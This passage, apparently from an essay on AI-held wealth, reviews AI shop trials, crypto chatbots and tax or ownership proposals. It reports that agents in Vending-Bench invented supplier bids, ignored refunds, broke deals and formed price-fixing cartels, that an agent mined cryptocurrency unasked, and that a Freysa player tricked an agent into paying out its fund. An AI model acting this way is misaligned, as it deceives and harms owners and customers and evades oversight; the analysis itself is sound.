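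The lack of beneficiaries could matter more. Thellusson's family and the Unitarians went to court because they wanted the money for themselves. An AI-run company with no shareholders would have nobody in their position, so any challenge would have to come from creditors, tax officials or a government with a claim to ownerless property. These challengers might not face much opposition in court. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania refused to hear an appeal by Holdeen's trustees because their only interest was in keeping the trusts going, and a program's only interest might likewise be in keeping its company going. A court could order Holdeen's trustees to hand over the income, but such an order might not work if a program held the only key to the money.

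The old funds were also tiny compared with the economies around them, so we can't learn from them what would happen if similar funds held most of a country's capital. Over-accumulation might then become a problem as well.

Courts would have less time to act if returns were high. A judge struck down the accumulation in Holdeen's 1945 trust after 32 years. In that time, a fund grows to three and a half times its size at 4 per cent a year, and to more than 4,000 times its size at 30 per cent, the higher return in the saving race.

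## Trials and real cases of software handling money

The old accumulating funds all depended on human trustees. Since 2025, researchers have tested what happens when software makes the decisions, usually by giving an AI agent a small shop to run. Other people have given chatbots cryptocurrency, sometimes far more than any of the shops had.

### A fridge in an office

*Project Vend*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025, describes how Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It was told in its instructions that it owned the business and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In Anthropic's chart, the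 business's net worth starts at about $1,000 and ends a little under $800.

Most of its mistakes came from giving customers whatever they asked for. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become an office joke, at a loss. It offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it agreed to stop, but it started again within days. It also missed a chance to profit when someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it only promised to keep the request in mind.

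The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that by December newer models were running vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and rarely had a loss-making week. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to better tools and to making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. The new agent cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots, which is a bad sign for owners who hope to use one AI system to supervise another.

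The agents did badly against people trying to cheat them. Futurism reports that when Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in its newsroom, the agent started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent that sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The seven machines covered in the report had total sales of just over $14,000, and none had made a meaningful profit.

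The agents never had full control of the money either. In the second phase, Claudius couldn't pay for purchases itself, so a person had to approve each one. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand. When its staff once failed to answer for half an hour, the chief executive agent could do nothing but fill its notes with talk of a "nuclear" payment crisis. Andon Labs also found that no agent had refused maintenance or a shutdown. That is mildly reassuring, but the agents had little chance to keep money from anyone because they couldn't spend it without a person's help.

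Anthropic has since tried a market with agents on both sides, which *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) treats as the third stage of the same work. In Project Deal, Claude agents negotiated over the belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Employees with a stronger model got better prices, and those with a weaker one didn't notice the disadvantage. Every agent was acting for a person, so all the gains and losses went to people.

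### A simulated year

Andon Labs also tests business skills in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the original 2025 version, by the company's founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, an agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. The best model averaged about $2,200, while a person who tried it once finished with $844. Some runs failed badly. In one, the agent decided to close the business, noticed that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report it to the FBI as theft.

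The second version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the starting money and daily fee are the same as in the first version, and an agent goes bankrupt after missing ten payments. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in late 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026.

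The newest record comes from a version in which several agents run competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Along the way, it invented bids from suppliers, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, and broke agreements with its rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that one rival, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

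Other models show a similar pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In separate business simulations, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and made less money. A handful of models can't establish a rule, but if less honest models generally make more money, owners who choose their software by its profits will tend to choose those models, which might then deceive the owners too.

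Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can make money, but not whether it would hand that money over. Nobody in the simulation owns the business or asks for a dividend. Andon Labs could easily test this by having an owner demand half the balance midway through the year, since an agent that optimizes only for its final score would have a reason to refuse, stall or hide the money.

### A shop with human staff

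In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna found painters, chose the goods and hired two people. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) adds that Luna got the work schedule so wrong that the shop had to close for three days.

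By September just over $60,000 was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the shop took in about $20,000 over the first five months and spent about the same amount on running the AI model. Sales therefore averaged roughly $130 a day. In the spring, Luna had calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

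The true loss is probably larger. If the $20,000 of revenue went back into the budget, Luna could have spent about $60,000. Five months' rent was $37,500, and the AI model cost $20,000. That leaves $2,500 for stock, decorating and two full-time workers, which can't be enough, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs separately. An agent that had to cover all its own costs, like the file-storage program in Maxwell's essay, would be worse off than these figures show.

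Andon Labs owns the shop Andon Market through a subsidiary, and the workers are legally Andon Labs' employees, as Fortune (2026) notes. This legal structure is much like that of the AI-managed subsidiary in Delaware's draft bill. Yet the shop advertises itself as San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique", and its website carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Luna, the shop's AI, also introduced itself as the owner in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, but when the reporter asked whether it got paid, it replied that the shop was "fully owned by Andon Labs Inc."

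Luna also has less control than the publicity suggests. It recommended dismissing a worker who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs prompted it to look up its own attendance policy. People at the company then reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). A clerk quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist.

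Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm in the same way, with an agent called Mona. It took in over $4,000 in its first fourteen days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. PYMNTS also describes two unusual deals, in which one customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. If both deals fell within those fourteen days, they account for nearly a third of the total. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). In November the café was still losing money, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). Mona had seen unsold pastries going to waste over the summer and stopped ordering fresh food. Waste and customer numbers both then fell.

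If either business ever makes a profit, that will be evidence that software can run a shop, but not that it can own one, since the profit will go to Andon Labs. Of the linked claims about machine wealth, these trials test whether machines can do the work and, to a small extent, whether they can take control. So far the work isn't good enough for anyone to want to give them more control, though it improved a lot between early 2025 and 2026.

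### The chatbot with a million dollars

Truth Terminal has come closest to the popular idea of a rich machine. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, built the chatbot and gave it an account on X in 2024. That July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen liked its posts enough to send it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October a stranger created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, named after a joke religion the bot kept writing about, and fans sent some of the coins to the bot's wallet. The bot promoted GOAT, the price soared, and within weeks the wallet was worth over a million dollars on paper.

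Ayrey controlled the wallet and reviewed the bot's posts before they went out. He later said he was setting up a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to look after the bot's assets until the law might allow the bot to own them. Such a non-profit would be a real step towards wealth without a human owner, but its human directors would hold title and could decide what to do with the money.

The million dollars was also worth less than it seemed, because GOAT lost more than 90 per cent of its peak price within months, and selling a large holding quickly would have driven the price down. Truth Terminal shows that a program can attract money by being entertaining. The people who benefited were mostly traders who sold early, at the expense of those who bought late.

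In November 2024, an experiment called Freysa put an AI agent in charge of a prize fund. Its developers told the agent never to release the money and charged people for each attempt to get it to pay out. Most of each fee went into the fund, which grew to about $47,000. After 481 failed attempts, a player convinced the agent that its function for sending money was for receiving it, and the agent transferred everything. The agent had refused the earlier requests on its developers' instructions, and the rules of the game ensured that the money would eventually go to a person.

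Other agents have lost money to ordinary break-ins. In March 2025 someone got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency, and made it send away about $100,000. The agent's control of its wallet depended on the panel's security. The same weakness that exposes an owner to theft would help a court recover money from a program with no owner.

### Payments built for programs

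Several companies now offer ways for agents to pay for things. One of the best known is x402, a standard that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. A program requests data from a website, and the site responds with a price. The program then signs a payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the site checks the payment and sends the data. The process takes seconds and doesn't require an account or a card, so it suits very small payments.

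x402 has handled many payments but little money. By the end of 2025, Coinbase was citing more than 100 million payments. In March 2026, the news site CoinDesk reported figures from the data firm Artemis that put traffic at about $28,000 a day, or roughly 20 cents a payment. Artemis judged about half of the transactions to be artificial, such as people paying themselves to make a service look busy. At that rate, genuine trade would total around $5 million a year, less than many single supermarkets take. An earlier surge, in October 2025, came largely from people using x402 to buy a speculative coin.

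Even the genuine half of the payments doesn't measure trade between machines that act for themselves. A payment record shows two addresses and an amount, but not whether the buyer was an AI agent or a simple script, or who wanted the data. Usually a person or company did, because one of them has to put money into the wallet before a program can spend it.

Google's system, announced in September 2025, makes this explicit by requiring a "mandate", a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy. A mandate might allow an agent to spend up to $200 on concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The agent decides when to buy, but the user owns the money and the tickets. Designs like this exist because banks and shops want to know whom to hold responsible, and that commercial pressure discourages ownerless agents even without a new law.

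### Coins without keys

Some wealth is already out of everyone's reach, even without machines that pursue goals of their own. If someone loses the key to their bitcoins, no one can reset it. James Howells, a Welshman, has spent years trying to recover a hard drive that went to the local dump in 2013 and that he says holds the key to 8,000 bitcoins. In January 2025 a High Court judge threw out his attempt to make the council let him search for it.

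Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in 2020 that about 3.7 million of the 18.6 million bitcoins then in existence were lost. It counted coins as lost if they hadn't moved for at least five years, so the estimate could include coins whose owners still had the keys. The same method would have counted as lost the 80,000 bitcoins that somebody moved in July 2025 after they had sat untouched since 2011. Only a few losses are certain. In 2011, for example, the exchange Mt. Gox accidentally sent 2,609 bitcoins in a form that nobody can spend, because the conditions for spending them are impossible to meet.

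Errors in programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain can trap money. In November 2017, a user of wallets made by the company Parity found that a piece of code shared by 587 of the wallets had no owner. He made himself its owner, apparently by accident, and then deleted it. The wallets still held 513,774 ether, worth about $150 million at the time, but no longer had any instructions for sending it.

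In 2025 Conor Grogan, an executive at Coinbase, added up the known mistakes of this kind and found that they had lost at least 913,000 ether, or about 0.8 per cent of the total supply. His method has the opposite bias from Chainalysis's because it counts only losses that somebody has identified, which leaves out ether whose owners forgot a password and told no one.

Thousands of people run Ethereum's software, and if enough of them agree to change it, they can move any coin, even one described as "out of everyone's reach". They did this in 2016 to reverse a theft of about 3.6 million ether. In 2018 developers proposed a similar change to rescue the Parity wallets, but 55 per cent of a vote weighted by holdings went against it. The money is stuck partly because the other users chose not to free it. A program that hoarded coins on such a network would depend on the same people not to change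 the software and take them.

Losing coins also harms society much less than hoarding factories would, because a bitcoin can't feed or house anyone. If a fifth of all coins disappear and the total value of bitcoin stays the same, each remaining coin is worth 25 per cent more, so the losers' wealth passes to the other holders. But if a machine bought a power station and used the electricity only for itself, people would lose that electricity. Lost coins are therefore good evidence that assets can outlast anyone's control of them, but a poor guide to how much people would lose if machines held real resources.

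### Has any program kept its money?

Some simple programs already accumulate money that nobody can withdraw. On the exchange Uniswap, people trade against a pool of two currencies that other people have supplied. In its second version, a fee of 0.3 per cent of every trade stays in the pool, and the people who supplied the money hold shares that let them withdraw it. Creators of new coins often destroy their shares to prove to buyers that they can't take the money in the pool. The fees on those shares then build up, and nobody can collect them. If such a pool handles $1 million of trades a day, it gains $3,000 a day.

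This meets the definition of machine-held assets, since the program keeps the income and uses the money according to its rules. But it hardly supports the fear that such assets could stop serving people. The pool serves the people who trade with it, and anyone who holds the new coin can sell it to the pool for the more valuable currency held there. If most holders did so, they would take out most of that currency.

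| Case | Who holds title | Who can move the money | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | The companies running the trial | Staff, often at the agent's request | The companies, and customers who got bargains |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs, through a subsidiary | Luna, with staff able to overrule it | The workers and suppliers so far |
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey, or the non-profit he planned | Ayrey | Mostly traders who sold early |
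| Freysa | Unclear while the game lasted | The agent, under its developers' rules | The winner and the developers |
| An agent paying through x402 | Whoever funded the wallet | The agent, and usually the funder too | The funder and the seller |
| Frozen Parity wallets | The original owners | Nobody, unless the network changes | Other holders of ether, slightly |
| A Uniswap pool with destroyed shares | Nobody, or nobody obvious | Traders, by exchanging one coin for another | Traders |

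No AI agent is known to have built up assets that people couldn't take back. In October 2024, the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain research group Flashbots deliberately came close by putting a chatbot on sealed hardware, where it generated its own passwords and the key to its own wallet. Its developers couldn't log in to its accounts, but they had set a timer to restore their access after a week. Whoever ran the hardware could also have switched it off, though that would have destroyed the key without recovering the money. The experiment shows that locking out the owner is technically possible today, but not that an agent in that position could earn enough to cover its own costs.

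In a December 2025 paper, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency during training, though nobody had asked it to. The team noticed because of security alerts and tightened its restrictions. The agent diverted computing power, but the paper doesn't describe any wealth that it kept.

The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. Blockchains are public, so a large balance is easy to see, but the record doesn't show who has the key. A program that hoarded its coins would look like a patient investor or someone who had lost their key. Someone who had released an agent to avoid tax would keep quiet about it, and most of the detailed accounts come from companies that sell or test AI. Investigators would do better to look at transactions than at balances. An agent that supports itself has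 to keep paying for servers, so they could search for addresses that earn money, regularly pay hosting companies, and never send anything to an exchange where a person could turn it into cash.

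## Proposals to keep human claims on output

As far as anyone knows, no program has accumulated wealth that people couldn't take back, so governments can still decide what would happen to such wealth. They could tax what machines earn and pay the money to people, give people shares in the companies that own the machines, or restrict what a machine may hold. Economists wrote most of the published proposals to address inequality between people, and some work quite differently when the large saver is a machine.

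### What a tax does to the saving race

This illustration uses the same saving habits as the earlier saving race. Machines and people earn the same return. Machines reinvest all their after-tax income, and people save 60 per cent of their income. The government taxes only the machines and gives all the revenue to people.

Without a tax, the machines' share of wealth tends towards 100 per cent. A 20 per cent tax holds it at 62.5 per cent in the long run. If the return is 10 per cent, machine wealth grows by 8 per cent a year after tax. People's wealth would grow by only 6 per cent from their own capital income, but they also save part of the tax revenue paid to them. These savings add almost nothing while machines own little, so the machines' share rises. As it rises, the payments grow relative to what people own, and human wealth grows faster until it matches the machines' 8 per cent.

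The growth rates meet when machines own 5 units for every 3 that people own. People then earn 0.30 on their own capital and receive 0.10 in tax. They save 60 per cent of this 0.40, or 0.24, which is 8 per cent of 3. For any tax rate t and human saving rate s, the machine share settles at

(1 − t − s) / ((1 − t)(1 − s)),

as long as t is below 1 − s. At 40 per cent, machines keep 60 per cent of their income, exactly the fraction that people save. People's own savings now keep pace with the machines, and the tax money puts them ahead, so the machine share shrinks towards zero. A higher rate only makes it shrink faster.

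| Tax on machine income | Machine share in the long run | Long-run growth of human wealth at a 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 6% |
| 10% | 83% | 9% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 8% |
| 30% | 36% | 7% |
| 40% or more | 0% | 6% |

In the very long run, people's wealth grows fastest under a low tax, because the machines keep saving and people live partly off the result. If machines start with 1 per cent of all wealth, a 20 per cent tax delays the point at which they own half from 115 years to about 275.

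The 40 per cent threshold doesn't depend on the rate of return, provided machines and people earn the same one. If machines earned 12 per cent and people 10, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. The tax also has to apply before machines deduct what they reinvest, because a machine that reinvests all its income and can deduct it has no taxable income.

### How much to harvest

Korinek and Lockwood treat the choice of rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much to cut from a growing forest. In their model a single AI entity owns all the capital. It spends part of its resources on aims of its own that help nobody, pays tax on the rest and reinvests what remains. People live on the tax. If people value consumption logarithmically, so that each doubling adds the same amount to their welfare, then the tax rate τ affects their lifetime welfare through

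ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²,

where β is the weight they give next year's welfare relative to this year's. The first term is the gain from taking more every year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The sum is highest when τ = 1 − β. With β at 0.96, the best rate is 4 per cent a year.

That number depends heavily on the model's assumptions. When Korinek and Lockwood assume that people are less willing to trade consumption today for consumption later, and that capital earns 20 per cent, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent. These rates also apply to capital, so they can't be compared directly with the income taxes in the illustration. A 4 per cent levy on capital takes roughly 40 per cent of the income if the return is 10 per cent, but only 13 per cent if the return is 30 per cent. In the illustration, the levy would nearly eliminate machine wealth in the slower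 economy but leave machines with 77 per cent of everything in the faster one.

Korinek and Lockwood prefer a tax on consumption while people still do most of the consuming, and would use the harvesting tax only if machines absorb a large part of output. A constant consumption tax of 25 per cent has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on the wealth people already hold. It doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend.

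A consumption tax would collect nothing from a machine that reinvests its income forever. Trammell and Patel remark that taxing consumption is much the same as taxing capital income, since every dollar invested will eventually be consumed. That assumption is reasonable for a family, whose heirs will probably spend the money sooner or later, but not for a machine that never consumes.

Corporate taxes are a possible starting point because they already apply to legal entities that aren't human. But they let companies deduct depreciation and interest, which comes close to exempting the ordinary return on capital. A harvesting tax would have to take part of that return. Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents, meaning returns above the minimum an investor requires, at rates approaching 100 per cent. In practice, rents are hard to distinguish from rewards for taking risks.

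### Why a token tax fades

Language models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and AI companies usually charge by the token. A token tax would add to that charge, while a compute tax would fall on chips and data centres. Growiec and colleagues rank these and other taxes by how much each would reduce inequality among people, assuming the government pays out the revenue equally as a universal basic income (UBI).

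They put the token tax last. At first it might work better than a capital tax, because very few people own the leading AI companies. But under full automation, as described earlier, income shifts from AI software to the hardware it runs on. If AI services earn 20 per cent of national income, a 25 per cent tax on them raises 5 per cent of national income. When their share falls to 1 per cent, the same tax raises 0.25 per cent.

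This depends on separating payment for software from payment for hardware. A customer's bill for tokens covers both, so a percentage tax on the whole bill would partly be a tax on chips and might last much longer than Growiec and colleagues expect. A fixed charge per token has worse problems. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports two objections from one critic, Dave Friedman. Prices per token have fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge soon becomes either crushing or trivial. AI companies also decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could use fewer for the same work.

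Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when a final customer buys them, and exempt businesses, as value-added taxes do. This avoids discouraging production, but machine-run companies that sold only to each other would owe no token tax.

Growiec and colleagues expect universal basic income to last if taxes on capital fund it and it rises with capital income. Under full automation, a 50 per cent capital tax would halve the spread of incomes if the government paid out the revenue equally. Consumption taxes do less, especially if owners save a lot. By their formula, a 25 per cent consumption tax narrows the spread by 9 per cent if everyone saves 60 per cent of their income, and by only 2 per cent if everyone saves 90 per cent. A capital tax at the same rate narrows it by 25 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood rank consumption taxes higher mainly because they ask how to raise money without discouraging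 investment, rather than how to narrow the spread of incomes.

Linking a universal basic income to capital income is essential. Suppose the payment starts at a third of average income and never rises. If average income grows by 10 per cent a year, after 50 years the payment will be less than a third of 1 per cent of average income.

An advantage of taxing land and energy is that nobody can move land abroad. But Trammell and Patel estimate that at most 5 per cent of income goes to natural resources. If a government tried to collect more than the land earned, nobody would want to own the land.

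Growiec and colleagues discuss a variant of the compute tax called Plan A, which Thomas Larsen and others proposed in 2026. Countries would cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to make them, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The charge is harder to avoid than a tax on finished machines because companies must buy permits before they build anything.

The ranking measures inequality among people, which is only part of the problem. In the paper's equations, people become more equal as autonomous AI takes over capital, because the rich lose the most capital income. A policy could therefore rank high even if people as a group lost nearly everything.

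### Does the tax have to be global?

A country that taxes capital heavily may lose it. Trammell and Patel argue that, once capital can fully replace labour, a steep global tax on capital or its income will be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. They also argue that full automation will let capital leave a country much faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its tax, leaves existing equipment in place but puts all new money into the other. At a 5 per cent return, it takes about a decade for the investor to have twice as much capital in the other country as in the one that raised its tax, compared with less than a year at 100 per cent.

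Trammell and Patel also cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year, so an owner who wants to leave a country can stop replacing them there. A factory that needs no workers can operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space. Other countries can pressure tax havens today because the havens have small economies, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to sanction it.

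Albrecht doubts that the economy will reach the point where this reasoning applies. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines can replace people perfectly, or if capital keeps earning enough to attract new saving however much capital there already is. Capital's share could instead rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop. Until the economy reaches that point, Albrecht argues, a capital tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on 4 per cent after tax, a 20 per cent tax means equipment must earn 5 per cent before tax. Investors then buy less equipment, so each worker has less to work with and wages are lower.

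Albrecht's argument is persuasive for human savers but weaker for a machine that reinvests everything, because such a machine doesn't need a minimum return to keep saving. Taxing it still slows investment, but doesn't lead it to spend more and save less. A government would therefore do less damage by taxing machine-held capital than by taxing capital in general, if it could tell them apart. That would be difficult for an AI-run company with a few human shareholders.

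Wossnig's model suggests that a country can tax some of foreign owners' AI income without a world treaty. He simulates an economy such as Britain's, which imports AI from American or Chinese owners. Local firms pay the owners a licence fee for the software. The fee leaves the country, so taxes on local profits, robots and computing mostly miss it. The country can reach this income by taxing AI revenue earned there or by requiring firms to withhold tax from the fee before they send it abroad.

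In Wossnig's cautious case, the fee is about an eighth of output, and foreigners still end up with about 70 per cent of the capital stock. If AI suppliers gain pricing power and take over whole jobs, the fee could reach a quarter of output or more. Wossnig presents these figures as results of his assumptions, not forecasts. Customers might also bear part of the tax through higher prices, and the owner's wealth would keep growing elsewhere. A country where the owners live would need a different policy, such as a progressive wealth tax.

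### Shares that nobody can sell

Universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone a share in productive assets instead of a cash payment. Growiec and colleagues rate it at least as highly as a universal basic income (UBI) funded by a capital tax. Both can produce the same incomes, but UBC also changes who owns the capital, and its payments rise automatically with capital income. Under a capital tax, a few people still own nearly everything and have good reasons to hide assets, move them abroad and lobby for a smaller UBI.

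Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares. Someone with an urgent bill would sell, and whoever saved most would buy. The likely buyers are the machines, so if people could sell freely, the shares would end up with the machines, which the policy was meant to prevent. A ban on sales would also have to cover loans, because a person who promises a lender thirty years of dividends has more or less sold the share. Trammell and Patel similarly suggest that poorer people might need a limit on how fast they can spend their capital, since without wages they could never earn it back.

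A ban on selling shares is a particular drawback when software runs the company. Shareholders who can't make a company pay dividends can normally sell their shares to somebody more patient, but UBC holders can't. If the software reinvests everything, the shares are worth nothing to them. UBC therefore needs a rule requiring companies to pay dividends, or a public fund with enough votes to make them do so.

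*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over their work and expect the rich to get most of the AI workers. Households all save more beforehand to secure a bigger share, so none of them gains one. One-year interest rates rise from about 3 per cent to between 10 and 16 per cent. If the government instead gives each household one AI worker to replace its own labour, this competition to save does not occur.

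Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments buy stakes in AI companies early, as a kind of insurance. The stakes would become valuable if AI takes over most work, just as tax revenue from wages collapses. If AI disappoints, the stakes would earn little, but wages would still provide tax revenue. However, a government that buys shares at the market price pays for whatever growth investors already expect. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Mark Garman that would instead require large firms to transfer part of their shares to a public fund. The amount would depend on a firm's sales in the country, so the firm couldn't reduce it by moving its headquarters abroad.

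The Windfall Clause, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, would have AI companies commit in advance to giving away a large part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of the world's output. That is now more than $1 trillion a year, which no company has come close to earning. The proposal's main attraction is that a company gives up very little by signing early. But the company could later stay under the threshold by spending more on research and training, since both reduce its profit.

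### What companies and governments have proposed

AI companies have suggested several of these policies themselves. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of possible responses to AI's economic effects, which included taxes on computing or tokens and national wealth funds with stakes in AI. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay them the returns directly. Neither document committed its company to handing over a fixed share of its own stock. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to the note published with Korinek and Lockwood's paper, which adds that Anthropic had no say in the analysis.)

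Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a 3 per cent levy on revenue from the use of AI models, as Wossnig reports. On $100 billion of revenue, that would raise $3 billion, about $9 per American. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo wants a 10 per cent levy, roughly the rate American employers pay in payroll tax, and would set the money aside for displaced workers. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, has put a token tax in her programme to pay for a similar fund, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued for a tax on the energy that data centres use.

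In February 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to draw up a plan for an American sovereign wealth fund. The order's stated aims included lower taxes and stronger public finances, but not a dividend for citizens. That August the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, a chipmaker and important AI supplier. Any benefit to citizens from the stake depends on what later governments do with the proceeds.

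All of these proposals assume that AI companies have owners who can pay. They are plans for sharing wealth among people, and none deals with an AI system that keeps its own earnings.

### Limiting what a machine may hold

Governments could instead require every machine-held asset to have a human beneficial owner. Delaware's draft bill does something close to this by dissolving an AI-run company that loses its only member. Under the money-laundering definition, a person can qualify as a beneficial owner through control alone, so the requirement should specify a right to the income. Otherwise, a company could pay somebody a small fee to appear on the register. Even with that wording, the rule would allow one person to own all of these assets.

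*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "passport" for each AI agent or robot above a certain size, recording its legal owner, place of operation, tasks and energy use. The owner would pay a contribution based on the value the machine added. Owners who trained workers or created new jobs would pay less. Part of the revenue would go into a public fund, and firms with large public grants or contracts would also give the fund between 1 and 5 per cent of their equity.

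Measuring the machine's contribution would be hard, and tax officials would have to defend their figures in court. One method Syed and colleagues suggest is the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds across every order in which they could have joined. If a worker and an AI system produce $100 together and nothing separately, whichever joins second adds the whole $100. The method therefore credits each with $50, regardless of what the worker earns or the software costs.

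A compulsory payout is simpler. Trammell and Patel suggest extending the spending rule for American foundations to rich individuals, and a legislature could also apply it to AI-run companies. They warn that the foundations' 5 per cent minimum would have little effect if returns were many times higher, and the tax illustration supports this. At a 10 per cent return, as noted earlier, that minimum is enough to stop machines from pulling ahead. At a 30 per cent return, with the payout going to people, it works like an income tax of only about 17 per cent and leaves machines with 70 per cent of all wealth. Setting the minimum as a share of income would be safer. Trammell and Patel also favour taxing inheritances, but that would do nothing here, because a machine can hold its assets indefinitely.

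Korinek has suggested a "human reservation", in which only people would have certain property rights. He gives no details, but offers it as an answer to the scarcity of resources nobody can make more of, such as land and energy. People who kept their land could continue to charge machines rent. Leases would be the obvious loophole, because a person's title to a farm would hardly matter if a machine could rent it for 999 years and pay in advance. The reservation would need short leases and a ban on sales, for the same reason as UBC. It would also have to spread land ownership more widely than today, or most people would have no claim to the rent.

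### If the holder hides, leaves or refuses

An ownerless program might be impossible to trace, operate from another country, or simply ignore a tax demand.

| Proposal | Nobody can trace the holder | The holder is abroad | The holder ignores the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on machine capital or income | Nobody to bill | Needs a treaty, or capital leaves | Fails unless the state can seize assets |
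| Levy that buyers withhold | Works if buyers comply | Works on sales to buyers at home | Works while it needs law-abiding buyers |
| Permits for chips and robots | Works at the factory | Needs the countries that make them | Limits new hardware only |
| UBC or a public fund | No shares to own | Works if the fund owns foreign shares | Shares may pay nothing |
| Windfall Clause | Nobody has signed it | Works if a court there enforces it | Fails |
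| Required human owner or payout | Fails | Depends on foreign law | Fails |
| Land and energy reserved for people | Works, since land is easy to find | Protects only land at home | Works while people can defend it |

The proposals that hold up best don't need the machine's cooperation, because they act on those it deals with or on something it needs. American law already requires businesses to withhold 24 per cent of certain payments to anyone who hasn't supplied a tax number. A similar rule for online services would collect money from a hidden program without anyone finding it, as long as its customers were ordinary firms, but would fail if they were hidden programs too. Permits have a similar advantage, because few companies can make advanced chips and authorities can find all of them.

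Combining measures would help with some of the gaps. A program would have to register to avoid the withholding tax, and registration would bring it under the rules on human owners and payouts. Bounties might bring in some of the programs that don't register.

A government needs physical control over a machine that defies the law, such as the ability to cut off its electricity or refuse it new chips. Growiec and colleagues write that if AI takes over all capital, "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant", and they leave that case out of their ranking. Korinek and Lockwood consider an AI entity that has its own aims but still pays whatever tax the government sets.

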